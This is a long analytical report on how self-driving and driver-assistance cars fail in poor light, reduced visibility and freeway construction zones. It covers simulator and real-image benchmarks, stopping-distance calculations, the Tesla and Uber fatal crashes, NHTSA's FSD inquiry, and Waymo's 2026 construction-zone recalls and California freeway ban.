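The obvious check would be to train the pixel-labelling model on overcast images. Sun and colleagues did something similar for other conditions, but not for overcast skies. They adapted the model to each condition using unlabelled images, moving through intermediate stages such as late afternoon. In rain the score rose from 54.6 to 64.9, about a third of the way back to the clear-day score. At night it rose only from 42.8 to 47.3, and in fog it fell. Labelled images would presumably help more.

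They also tried a model that kept adapting frame by frame as day turned into night and back again. The model became more accurate in the dark, but it lost some of its daytime accuracy and did not regain it when daylight returned. A car could not safely rely on this method because the light changes this way every day.

Simulated weather differs from real weather. The darkest night in SHIFT has the sun only five degrees below the horizon, which outdoors is still twilight. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated some tests on BDD100K, a large collection of real driving video labelled by weather and time of day. Several detectors and pixel-labelling models, again trained on clear days, lost accuracy in roughly the same pattern as on SHIFT.

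Their most precise figures for real images concern calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% sure of a set of labels, about 90% of them should be right. The expected calibration error averages the gap:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where the sum runs over groups of predictions with similar confidence, and nₖ/n is each group's share of the total. On BDD100K the basic pixel-labelling model had an error of 9.6% on clear days, 9.9% under overcast skies, 10.6% at dawn or dusk and 48.6% at night. Two more elaborate ways of estimating confidence did better under cloud than in sunshine. In the simulator, by contrast, cloud raised the basic model's error from 3.3% to 14.2%.

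On real images, overcast skies made almost no difference to calibration, so the simulator probably exaggerates the harm. A model could still miss more cars under overcast skies and stay well calibrated if its confidence fell to match. Partly cloudy images also did unexpectedly badly, at 23.2%. Patchy light may be the reason, but BDD100K's very uneven numbers of images for different conditions could explain the result equally well. The night figure is alarming because a planner that relies on the model's confidence would get little warning of how often the model was wrong.

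### From lost accuracy to lost metres

On the road, what counts is how far away the car reliably recognises something in its path. A car moving at speed v, with a delay t before it brakes and a deceleration a, stops in

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and 85 metres from 65 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car must detect obstacles from much farther away on a freeway than on a city street.

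Suppose darkness halves the distance at which a car recognises a pedestrian, from 120 metres to 60. At 25 mph this makes no difference, because 60 metres is still nearly four times what the car needs. At 65 mph the car covers 14.5 metres before it starts braking, and it reaches the pedestrian at about 39 mph. Solving the formula for speed gives the fastest that a car can go and still stop within its recognition distance D:

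v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD)

A car that detects an obstacle 120 metres away can stop in time from up to 78 mph. The limit falls to 54 mph at 60 metres and 36 mph at 30 metres. A company can therefore make up for poor night vision by having its cars drive more slowly, if it knows how far away they can detect obstacles.

A reaction time of half a second is also optimistic. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for Google and Mercedes-Benz test cars in California in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. At 0.9 seconds, the 65 mph car needs about 97 metres to stop. On a wet road that halves its braking force, it needs 155 metres even with a half-second delay, and rain also reduces how far it can see.

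Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran one of the few recent tests to connect weather with stopping distance. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five off-the-shelf detectors processed its camera images. A scenario counted as a pass if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 while the car was still at least 25.55 metres from the sign. The first round had 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second, harsher round had 1,056.

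Fog and a low sun caused the most problems. Cloud was not among the leading causes, although the researchers suggest that heavy cloud could dim the scene and affect the cars much as nightfall does. That seems unlikely during the day, because an overcast sky still provides a lot of light.

In four of their worked examples, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, and it hurt detection much more than the weather did. The detectors reached the required confidence only at about 13.5 metres in clear daylight, about 12.5 metres on a rainy night, and 11 to 12 metres in daytime rain or at night with cloud, rain and fog together. With the braking figures used above, a car would cross the stop line at about 22 mph in the clear case and 25 mph in the worst. In a later run with full cloud, the heaviest rain, thick fog and a tree in front of the sign, average confidence at the stopping distance was 0.70,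 far higher than in clear weather with the ambulance in the way.

The detectors were trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, and used no lidar or radar. A few trials with a real car showed a similar decline. These results apply to generic vision models. A robotaxi company that trains on its own night driving data should do better, but no company has published comparable figures by light condition.

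### Two deaths and the explanations people gave

Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a white trailer. Tesla said that neither he nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer. This is plausible for the camera, since the white trailer would have had very little contrast against the bright sky.

That account of the crash is incomplete. Mobileye, which supplied the car's vision system, said that its automatic braking was meant to prevent rear-end collisions and was not designed to react to vehicles crossing the road. A darker trailer might have been easier for the camera to detect, but the system was still not designed to brake for it. The lighting did not affect the radar, but Musk explained that its software ignored returns that looked like overhead signs, to avoid unnecessary braking. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver should have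 been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds before the crash. At 74 mph, the car would have travelled about 230 metres in that time, more than twice the distance it needed to stop.

At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and an operator sat behind the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said the collision would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg came out of the shadows. Uber's dashcam video, in which she appears only at the last moment, seemed to support his account.

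The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, found otherwise in its 2019 report. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, and lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before. At about 44 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

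The software did not detect that a collision was coming until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the operator to respond in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone. Even if braking had begun half a second after the detection, the car would have hit at about 33 mph instead of the 39 mph reported by the NTSB.

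Detection succeeded, but classification, tracking, forecasting and planning all failed. A better night camera would not have fixed those failures, so the case is poor evidence that self-driving cars cannot see in the dark, though it is often cited as proof. It also can't show how a car without radar and lidar would have performed on the same street.

### The American inquiry into Tesla's cameras

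In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, after four reports of crashes on roads with reduced visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and it relies on cameras alone. The failure under investigation is closer to the one people imagined in Tempe. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

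The alleged defect is in Tesla's "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

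A last-moment alert does little to help a driver who has to take over. Vassilev and colleagues give human reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds. At 65 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to react travels 58 metres before touching the brake and needs about 128 metres in total to stop.

The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines "reduced visibility" to include glare, fog and airborne dust. According to a footnote, the car may be able to overcome ordinary rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights. The inquiry therefore does not cover overcast skies or night driving in general, even though night was the worst condition in SHIFT.

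Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to the company's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated the effect of glare. Working from raw pixel counts can recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove the noise that stray light adds. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the feature or in which cars, and in its July letter it asked whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

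In the same letter, NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The stopping-distance formula needs these figures. NHTSA also demands all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about relying on cameras alone. The document's contents are not public. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's page were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

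Nine crashes are few compared with the 3,203,754 vehicles that NHTSA estimates the engineering analysis covers. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles those cars drove in glare or fog, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for those conditions. Nine may also be an undercount, because Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. The crashes do show that the warning system failed several times when drivers needed it.

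Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall. The case was still at that stage in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described a new crash. Just before midnight on 13 October, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was engaged or that visibility played a part.

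### Dawn and dusk in the crash records

The most widely quoted figure on light and driverless systems comes from a study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. It used a matched design to compare 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driverless systems or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They found the driverless systems safer in most situations, but estimated their odds of a crash at 5.25 times those of human drivers at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times during turns.

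The first figure sounds like strong support for the complaint about light, but the design cannot bear that weight. The study sampled crashes and had no count of the miles that each group drove in each kind of light. What such data yield is an odds ratio,

(a/b) / (c/d)

where a and b are the driverless crashes at dusk and at other times, and c and d are the human ones. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 20% of its miles around dawn and dusk, when people commute, and human drivers only 5%. If both groups crash equally often per mile in every kind of light, the odds ratio is still (20/80)/(5/95), or 4.75. These percentages are invented, but they show that a difference in working hours could produce nearly the whole effect. Matching crashes on other features does not supply the missing mileage.

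The odds ratio can also rise because driverless cars crash less in daylight. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles in daylight and six at dusk, while driverless cars have one in daylight and six at dusk. With equal hours on the road, the odds ratio is 4, even though the driverless cars are no worse than people at dusk and much better in daylight.

The crash data also have problems. Companies have to report even minor contacts involving driverless systems, whereas many small collisions between human drivers never reach the police. A car can also be in a crash it didn't cause, as when a human driver dazzled by low sun runs into the back of a robotaxi that perceived the scene correctly. And because dawn and dusk are short, relatively few crashes happen then, so a handful of cases can change the result.

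Another reason for doubt is that an excess caused by weak light should be larger still at night, when cameras collect far fewer photons, yet Abdel-Aty and Ding single out dawn and dusk. Low sun could explain that pattern in a car that depends on cameras, but most driverless cars of those years also carried lidar and radar. The cars may still have a real weakness at dusk, and the 20% drop in SHIFT's detection score makes it worth looking for. Finding it would require crash rates per mile on the same streets at each hour of the day.

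## Construction zones in public service, up to the California freeway ban of 2026

Roadworks give a car extra information, much of which contradicts the painted lanes and the stored map, whereas darkness and fog take information away. A car can therefore go wrong in a construction zone at noon with every sensor working. Its perception software may fail to report a lane closure, or its planner may receive the report and choose the closed lane anyway. Either error can send the car towards road workers, and outsiders can seldom tell which one occurred. They have a better chance of finding out with Waymo's freeway failures of 2026, because the company had to explain them in writing to NHTSA.

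### Earlier cases in Arizona, San Francisco and China

Chafkin's example of a Waymo car stopped by a traffic cone probably came from Chandler, Arizona. In May 2021 Joel Johnson, a regular passenger who filmed his rides, was in a driverless Waymo minivan that had to turn right into a road where cones closed off the nearest lane. The minivan stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo said the car had detected an unusual situation and requested help from remote staff, who gave it the wrong guidance. When a roadside crew came to take over, the minivan drove off, then got stuck again.

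This car evidently detected the cones but had no workable plan for getting past them, and the remote staff made matters worse. Its mistakes were also cautious ones made at city speed, so the main harm was delay to other people.

On 15 August 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco drove into freshly poured concrete on Golden Gate Avenue and sank in. A spokeswoman for the city's public works department said that cones marked the site and workers with flags stood at each end of the block. Cruise confirmed the incident but did not publish the car's logs. The software must have either missed the cones or detected them without treating the street beyond as closed, and nobody outside the company knows which. It could plausibly also have mistaken the wet concrete for paving, because wet concrete is flat, grey and roughly level with the road.

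Three people died on 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in China's Anhui province. Crews had closed one side of the expressway for repairs and were diverting traffic to the other. According to the timeline Xiaomi published three days later, the car was doing 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system engaged when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning. Its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

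A car at 116 km/h covers about 64 metres in two seconds, but it needs about 103 metres to stop, given the half-second delay and firm braking assumed in the previous section. The system detected something, but probably too late for anyone to stop. Xiaomi also said that the car's separate emergency-braking function did not respond to cones or water-filled barriers, so part of the weakness was a known limit of the design. Critics pointed out that the car had cameras and radar but no lidar, though the timeline can't show whether lidar would have given an earlier warning. The crash is also weak evidence about driverless cars, because a human was supposed to be supervising.

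### What a closed freeway lane looks like to the software

American road crews close a freeway lane with a taper, a slanting row of cones that pushes traffic sideways out of the lane. For speeds of 45 mph or more, the federal manual on traffic control devices gives the length of the taper as

L = W × S

where L is in feet, W is the width of the closed lane in feet and S is the speed in miles per hour. A 12-foot lane on a 65 mph road needs a taper of 780 feet, or about 240 metres. The manual recommends placing the cones no more than 65 feet apart in the taper and no more than 130 feet apart alongside the closed lane.

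A gap of 130 feet between cones is about 40 metres, or some eight car lengths. Software that treats each cone as a small obstacle will find plenty of room to drive between them. To stay out of the closed lane, it has to treat the row of cones as a boundary. That lane is often empty, so it may otherwise be the most attractive path on the road.

A closed entrance ramp poses a different problem because the car's route, planned from a stored map, still runs up the ramp. A temporary sign may be the main indication that the car should go another way, and if the software ignores the sign, the car follows its planned route.

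A company can't solve either problem by making its cars as overcautious as the Chandler minivan. Stopping unnecessarily is a nuisance on a city street, but on a freeway it risks a high-speed rear-end collision. Freeway software has to keep cars out of closed lanes without making them brake or swerve at every stray cone.

### Thirteen cars in five weeks

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The problems that led to the first recall over construction zones began five months later.

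In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone on 11 April, and that five more did so on 19 April. Waymo described the zones as "pre-planned" and wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs.

Waymo's wording implies that the Phoenix cases were failures of recognition rather than decision-making, but it does not show what kind of recognition failure occurred. The cameras may have recorded the signs too poorly to read, or the network may have detected a sign and misclassified it. Since the closures were planned, someone knew about them beforehand, and Waymo could have stopped sending cars to those ramps even if its perception software had never read a sign.

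Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones separating the closed lane from the one next to it. The measures taken after Phoenix had evidently not prevented this. The committee met the next day and, "considering these and other events", restricted freeway driving again until Waymo could identify and address the root causes. Waymo did not describe or count the other events, so the count of 13 is a minimum.

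The clustering of these failures matters as much as their total. Five cars failed on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, whereas cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. The fleet-wide alerts that Waymo described in 2017 don't help here, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one doesn't send an alert, and the next car may enter the same lane. Waymo did not specify whether all seven Bay Area cars entered the same closure, but a common cause seems much more likely than seven unrelated errors.

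Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that Waymo suspended freeway rides as a result. A Waymo spokesperson said the company needed to integrate "recent technical learnings" into its software.

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which was every car with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a human driver. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. They all ran software with the same weakness, so any of them might have entered a closed lane in the same circumstances. The cars didn't have to go back to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and could send them the new software.

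### What "and/or" leaves open

Waymo defined the defect as the possibility that its cars would enter freeway construction zones and drive there at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. It used almost the same words about the seven Bay Area cars. Waymo left blank the separate field for the cause on NHTSA's form.

These are the two errors this section set out to separate, and Waymo's wording is true if either or both occurred. The company may have been protecting itself, since lawyers read such filings, but the two errors can also be hard to distinguish for an engineering reason.

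A planner commonly compares possible paths by adding up their expected costs. Let p be the probability, according to perception, that a lane is closed, and let C be the penalty that the engineers have set for driving in a closed lane. Entering the lane then costs p × C. If staying out means remaining close to some other hazard, such as a truck drifting over the line, at a cost of H, the car enters when

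p × C < H

In a hypothetical case, H and C are both 5, and p is only 0.3 because the software has only partly recognised the cones. The expected penalty for entering is 1.5, which is less than C, so the car enters. If engineers improve recognition until p is 0.9, the expected penalty rises to 4.5 and the car still enters. It also enters if they only double H to 10, which makes the expected penalty 3. The car stays out only if they make both changes, which raise the expected penalty to 9.

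Neither error alone explains what that car did. It failed to recognise the zone and also ranked the hazards wrongly. Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs hazards, and some newer networks do not calculate separate numerical penalties, so the calculation illustrates the difficulty but may not describe the Bay Area cars.

The phrase could also cover a mixed group, in which some of the seven cars missed the closure and others recognised it but moved over to avoid something. Or Waymo may still have been unsure of the causes when it wrote the sentence, though the dates make that slightly less likely. Waymo had restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed", and it had resumed by 2 July, the date of the amended filing, so although it kept "and/or", it should have known the causes by then.

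Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone and police chased it. He remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up". It eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

A planner should slow the car when the system detects roadworks. If Slade remembered correctly, the acceleration suggests that the software did not detect the construction zone, or no longer gave it much weight once the car was inside. Either way, the hazard that Waymo blamed for pushing cars into closed lanes can't be the whole explanation, because getting away from a hazard does not require driving fast for the rest of the closure. The account of the acceleration is one frightened passenger's recollection, and Waymo has not published the car's data.

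Weak sensors do not explain these failures particularly well. Cones are brightly coloured, stand upright and reflect light, and the recalled cars carried cameras, radar and lidar. The cars also drove between the cones, and Waymo's account mentions no collision with one. This suggests that the software had located at least some of the cones as obstacles, although a 40-metre gap is wide enough for a car to pass through by luck. On this evidence, the most likely failure in the Bay Area is that the software detected cones but did not recognise that together they closed the lane, or gave that conclusion too little weight when planning a path.

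### What the June update changed

An earlier version of the filing, dated 17 June and also published by NHTSA, only outlined the repair, which the July amendment described more specifically. The outline listed planned software improvements to keep cars out of construction zones and to detect when a car was in one, along with new operational procedures.

| Change, per the amended filing | Part of the system | Error it addresses |
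|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Perception | The car does not register the closure |
| Construction zones rank higher against other freeway hazards | Planner | The car enters a closed lane to avoid something else |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a zone | Planner | The car is already inside, at freeway speed |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a zone | Perception and planner | The car is inside and police or other crews have to deal with it |
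| Better identification of planned zones, to prevent entry | Operations | The company sends a car towards a closed ramp |
| More capability for remote assistance after a car enters | Remote staff | The car is inside and needs help to get out |

Waymo addressed both of the problems it had joined with "and/or", which was sensible if it could not separate them or if different cars had failed in different ways. But because the update made six changes at once, its success or failure can't be attributed to any one of them. If Waymo had improved only recognition and the incursions had stopped, outsiders could have concluded that recognition was the main problem.

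Half of the changes apply only once a car may be inside a zone, so Waymo was preparing for some cars to keep entering zones. Slowing down is probably the most valuable of these changes, because a car can stop from 45 mph in about 44 metres, roughly half the distance it needs from 65 mph. The car doesn't have to be certain that it is among roadworks to slow down; it only has to detect that it may be. But a car that has mistaken the closed lane for an ordinary empty lane will keep its speed.

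An earlier Waymo recall went more smoothly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers across roadways. Waymo finished installing new software across its fleet in December 2024 and reported that it had significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. Its Safety Board decided on the recall in May 2025, more than four months after the repair. Each of those failures left a dent and a report because the car had hit a solid object, whereas a car that drives between two cones may leave no evidence except its own log. This makes it harder for a company to find all such failures and to prove that it has stopped them.

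### Back on the freeways, in June and again in July

The two reported dates for the return to freeways appear to refer to different services. Waymo installed the new software from 16 to 29 June. According to the filing, it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but that phrase does not mention passengers.

Public freeway rides resumed about five weeks later, starting in Phoenix. Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The next day, KJZZ (2026), a Phoenix radio station, quoted a Waymo spokesperson as saying "We are welcoming riders on freeways again". The June date must therefore refer to something less than the full public service, perhaps empty cars, rides for employees or a limited set of routes, but Waymo didn't specify which.

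Waymo told TechCrunch, in a statement Gizmodo repeated, that it was resuming freeway operations across its entire service area, "including areas with construction". The last phrase suggests that its cars had been avoiding such areas in the meantime. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that freeway service in San Francisco and Los Angeles would follow within days.

Waymo had about a month between the two dates to try the repaired software on real freeways. It has not published how many miles the cars drove in that time, how many lane closures they encountered, or how many they handled correctly. An outsider would want these figures before accepting that the repair worked.

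Waymo extended its California service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. CBS News reported that freeway rides in Austin began in September. By November, the company offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported for CNN in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The five were the Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin, Los Angeles and Miami.

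### Eleven more entries in the autumn

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a filing for a new recall, numbered 26E086, Waymo later told NHTSA that its cars had been involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. These presumably include the one near Burlingame, given the date. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from the filing.

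On 6 November Waymo made a change meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Wilkins calls it a software update, but Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes it as a change to the operating limits, which fits the quoted words better. On 9 November, three more Waymo cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

If Infobae is right, those three entries show the weakness of using operating limits to keep cars out of roadworks. The car still has to recognise any closure that a crew set up early, moved or never announced. But Waymo may have known about the closures on 9 November, and its new limits may still have allowed cars near them.

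Waymo's counts from before and after the update are a poor guide to whether the repair worked. The company identified 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the update, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. The spring total leaves out the "other events", and the fleet and its freeway network had both grown by the autumn. If the cars drove three times as many freeway miles in October as in April, a similar count would mean that the rate per mile had fallen by about two-thirds. The available accounts also give no figure for the two months after public rides resumed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the software did well at first or whether the count only begins on 1 October.

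Waymo's figure for its whole service doesn't settle the matter either. In May the company told Fox Business that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate they would have met about 400,000 zones in the 40 days of autumn, or about 36,000 for each entry into a closed lane. Most of those zones were probably on city streets, where Waymo does most of its driving. If only one in a hundred was a freeway lane closure, the cars failed at about one closure in 360, which would be too often for a commercial driver to keep a licence for long.

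Even with these doubts, the autumn entries weaken the narrow version of the missing-data explanation, which is that adding enough examples will remove an error. Waymo had a large fleet, a specific failure to fix, data from at least 13 cases of it and a strong commercial incentive, but its cars still entered coned-off lanes months later. The evidence would be stronger if Waymo had disclosed how it improved recognition, because it may have retrained its networks on thousands of closures or relied mostly on hand-written rules and better scheduling. The autumn closures may also have looked quite different from those in May.

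### California's order

On 11 November, two days after the last three entries, the DMV prohibited Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. It announced the decision on 17 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, as saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment.

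Besides the three cars near Burlingame, the DMV cited a Waymo car's attempt on 6 November to pass highway-patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, and the similar incidents of 18 May. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department stressed that the new incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". So the DMV based its case largely on the recurrence of such incidents after Waymo had restricted its cars, repaired them and returned to the freeways.

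Rules that California finished revising in April 2026 allow the DMV to restrict part of a company's operation, for example by limiting where its cars may drive, instead of suspending its whole permit. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits in the state, and the company never restarted its robotaxi service. Waymo could still drive on city streets after the freeway ban. It told CBS News that it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on city streets across the country.

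A narrower penalty also has a safety advantage, because a regulator that can only shut a company down may hesitate to act on a failure that has not yet hurt anyone. By restricting only freeway driving, the DMV could act on the incursions without having to argue that Waymo's cars were unsafe everywhere.

The order has no end date and will stay in force until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken "effective corrective actions". The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Because it asked for both detection and response, it did not have to decide which had failed. The DMV has not said publicly how much evidence would be enough, or whether Waymo must pass a particular test.

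Waymo went further than the order required by suspending commercial freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, including those in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the DMV has no authority. A spokesperson told Kelety that the suspension took effect on the same Wednesday as the California order, although the public learned of it only the following week. The company said it was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The suspension makes sense whatever the cause, since all five markets used the same driving system and traffic cones look much the same in each state.

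### "No injuries or collisions"

Waymo responded to the order by saying that the recent encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". It later said the same of all 11 autumn entries. No source contradicts this, and it counts in the company's favour that the cars did not hit the cones, the equipment or the crews.

It is also weaker reassurance than it sounds. Suppose that each entry into a closed lane has the same chance p of ending in a collision. The probability that 11 entries would all pass without one is

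(1 − p)¹¹

which is still 5% when p is about 0.24. The clean record is therefore compatible, at the usual statistical threshold, with a collision risk of almost one in four per entry. The true risk is surely far lower, because much of a closed lane is empty at any given moment. But 11 entries are too few to show how low. They are also worth less than 11 separate trials if several cars went through the same closure at about the same time and found the same stretch clear.

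The DMV was judging what might have been in the lane. Crews close lanes so they can work in them, and they assume traffic will stay out. Infobae reported that transport unions and road workers' associations had renewed their warnings about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who often rely on eye contact with a driver to prevent an accident.

### A recall without a repair

Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers closed freeway lanes, on 19 November, along with a separate recall on how its cars respond to people directing traffic at intersections. The company said that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

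The filing also describes Waymo's cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which bears more directly on the cause. Wilkins attributes these words to the California DMV, apparently by mistake, since his link leads to the federal recall document. This phrase uses "and" where the June wording used "and/or", and it doesn't mention the competing freeway hazards. That suggests recognition was the main failure, but a few quoted words are weak evidence, particularly as "failing to avoid" only restates that the cars entered the closed lanes.

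The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while this one also covers the sixth, which has the newer cameras and redesigned lidar that the company introduced in February. Press accounts do not break down the 11 entries by generation, so the newer cars may have behaved better. But Waymo recalled them too, and if poor sensors had been the main cause, the company would have had good reason to say that its latest equipment had solved the problem.

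In June, Waymo had begun installing a software repair within days of deciding on the recall. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, the company was still developing one and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

NHTSA has so far only received Waymo's recalls in the closed-lane cases. The federal inquiries that The Straits Times listed in late November concerned other failures. NHTSA was examining nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles over illegal passes of stopped school buses, most of which happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy. NHTSA and the NTSB were also both investigating a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica.

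## Construction zones in tests and benchmarks

Waymo's recall filings leave open whether its cars missed the lane closures or detected them and drove in anyway. Researchers who test their own software can divide the task into steps and score each one. The software must first find the cones, signs and workers. It must then join the cones into a boundary, determine whether the car is approaching the zone, inside it or leaving it, find the temporary path, and drive along it.

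### Seeing cones without seeing a closure

Suppose ten cones close a lane, and a car's perception system detects each one independently with a probability of 0.9. The chance of detecting fewer than three is about one in 2.7 million, so the system will almost always detect that there are cones ahead. But the chance of detecting all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it will usually miss at least one. If the cones stand 40 metres apart, as they may beside a closed freeway lane, a single miss can leave an apparent opening of 80 metres.

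Linking each cone to its nearest neighbour does not solve this. Two cones on either side of an open lane may be only 4 metres apart, a tenth of the distance between neighbours in the same row, so the rule would draw a barrier across the lane the car is supposed to use. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in an older method that drew one outline around a group of objects, which could merge the two sides of an open corridor and report a blocked road. Stricter rules for joining cones produce fewer false blockages but more false gaps, and a false gap is one possible explanation for the Waymo cars that drove between cones in May 2026.

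If misses were also independent from one video frame to the next, the gaps would soon close, because the chance of missing the same cone in ten successive frames would be one in ten billion. Real misses last longer because their causes persist across frames, such as a truck hiding the cone, dirt covering its reflective band, or a type of cone that was missing from the network's training data.

Often the same cause affects the whole row. Suppose the software detects 99% of cones of familiar types but only 9% of an unfamiliar type, which crews use at one closure in ten. It still detects 90% of cones on average, and it now finds all ten cones at 81% of closures, up from 35%. But at about 9.5% of closures it finds fewer than three, so it hardly registers the closure. If a company publishes only an average detection rate, readers can't tell which of these two cars it has built. The second would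 also fit the way Waymo's failures came in clusters.

### Finding and naming the equipment

Most of the recent research relies on a public collection of images from Carnegie Mellon University. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection's 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 American cities. The researchers took about a third of the images in Pittsburgh with an iPhone and picked the rest from road-inspection videos. They labelled 15 kinds of object, including cones, drums, arrow boards and workers, and transcribed signs with 360 different wordings.

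ROADWork first tested two existing detectors, Detic and OpenSeeD, which accept the names of objects as text and can therefore search for things they weren't trained to find. They scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 for average precision. A standard detector trained on the ROADWork dataset scored 29.9, roughly seven times the higher of those scores.

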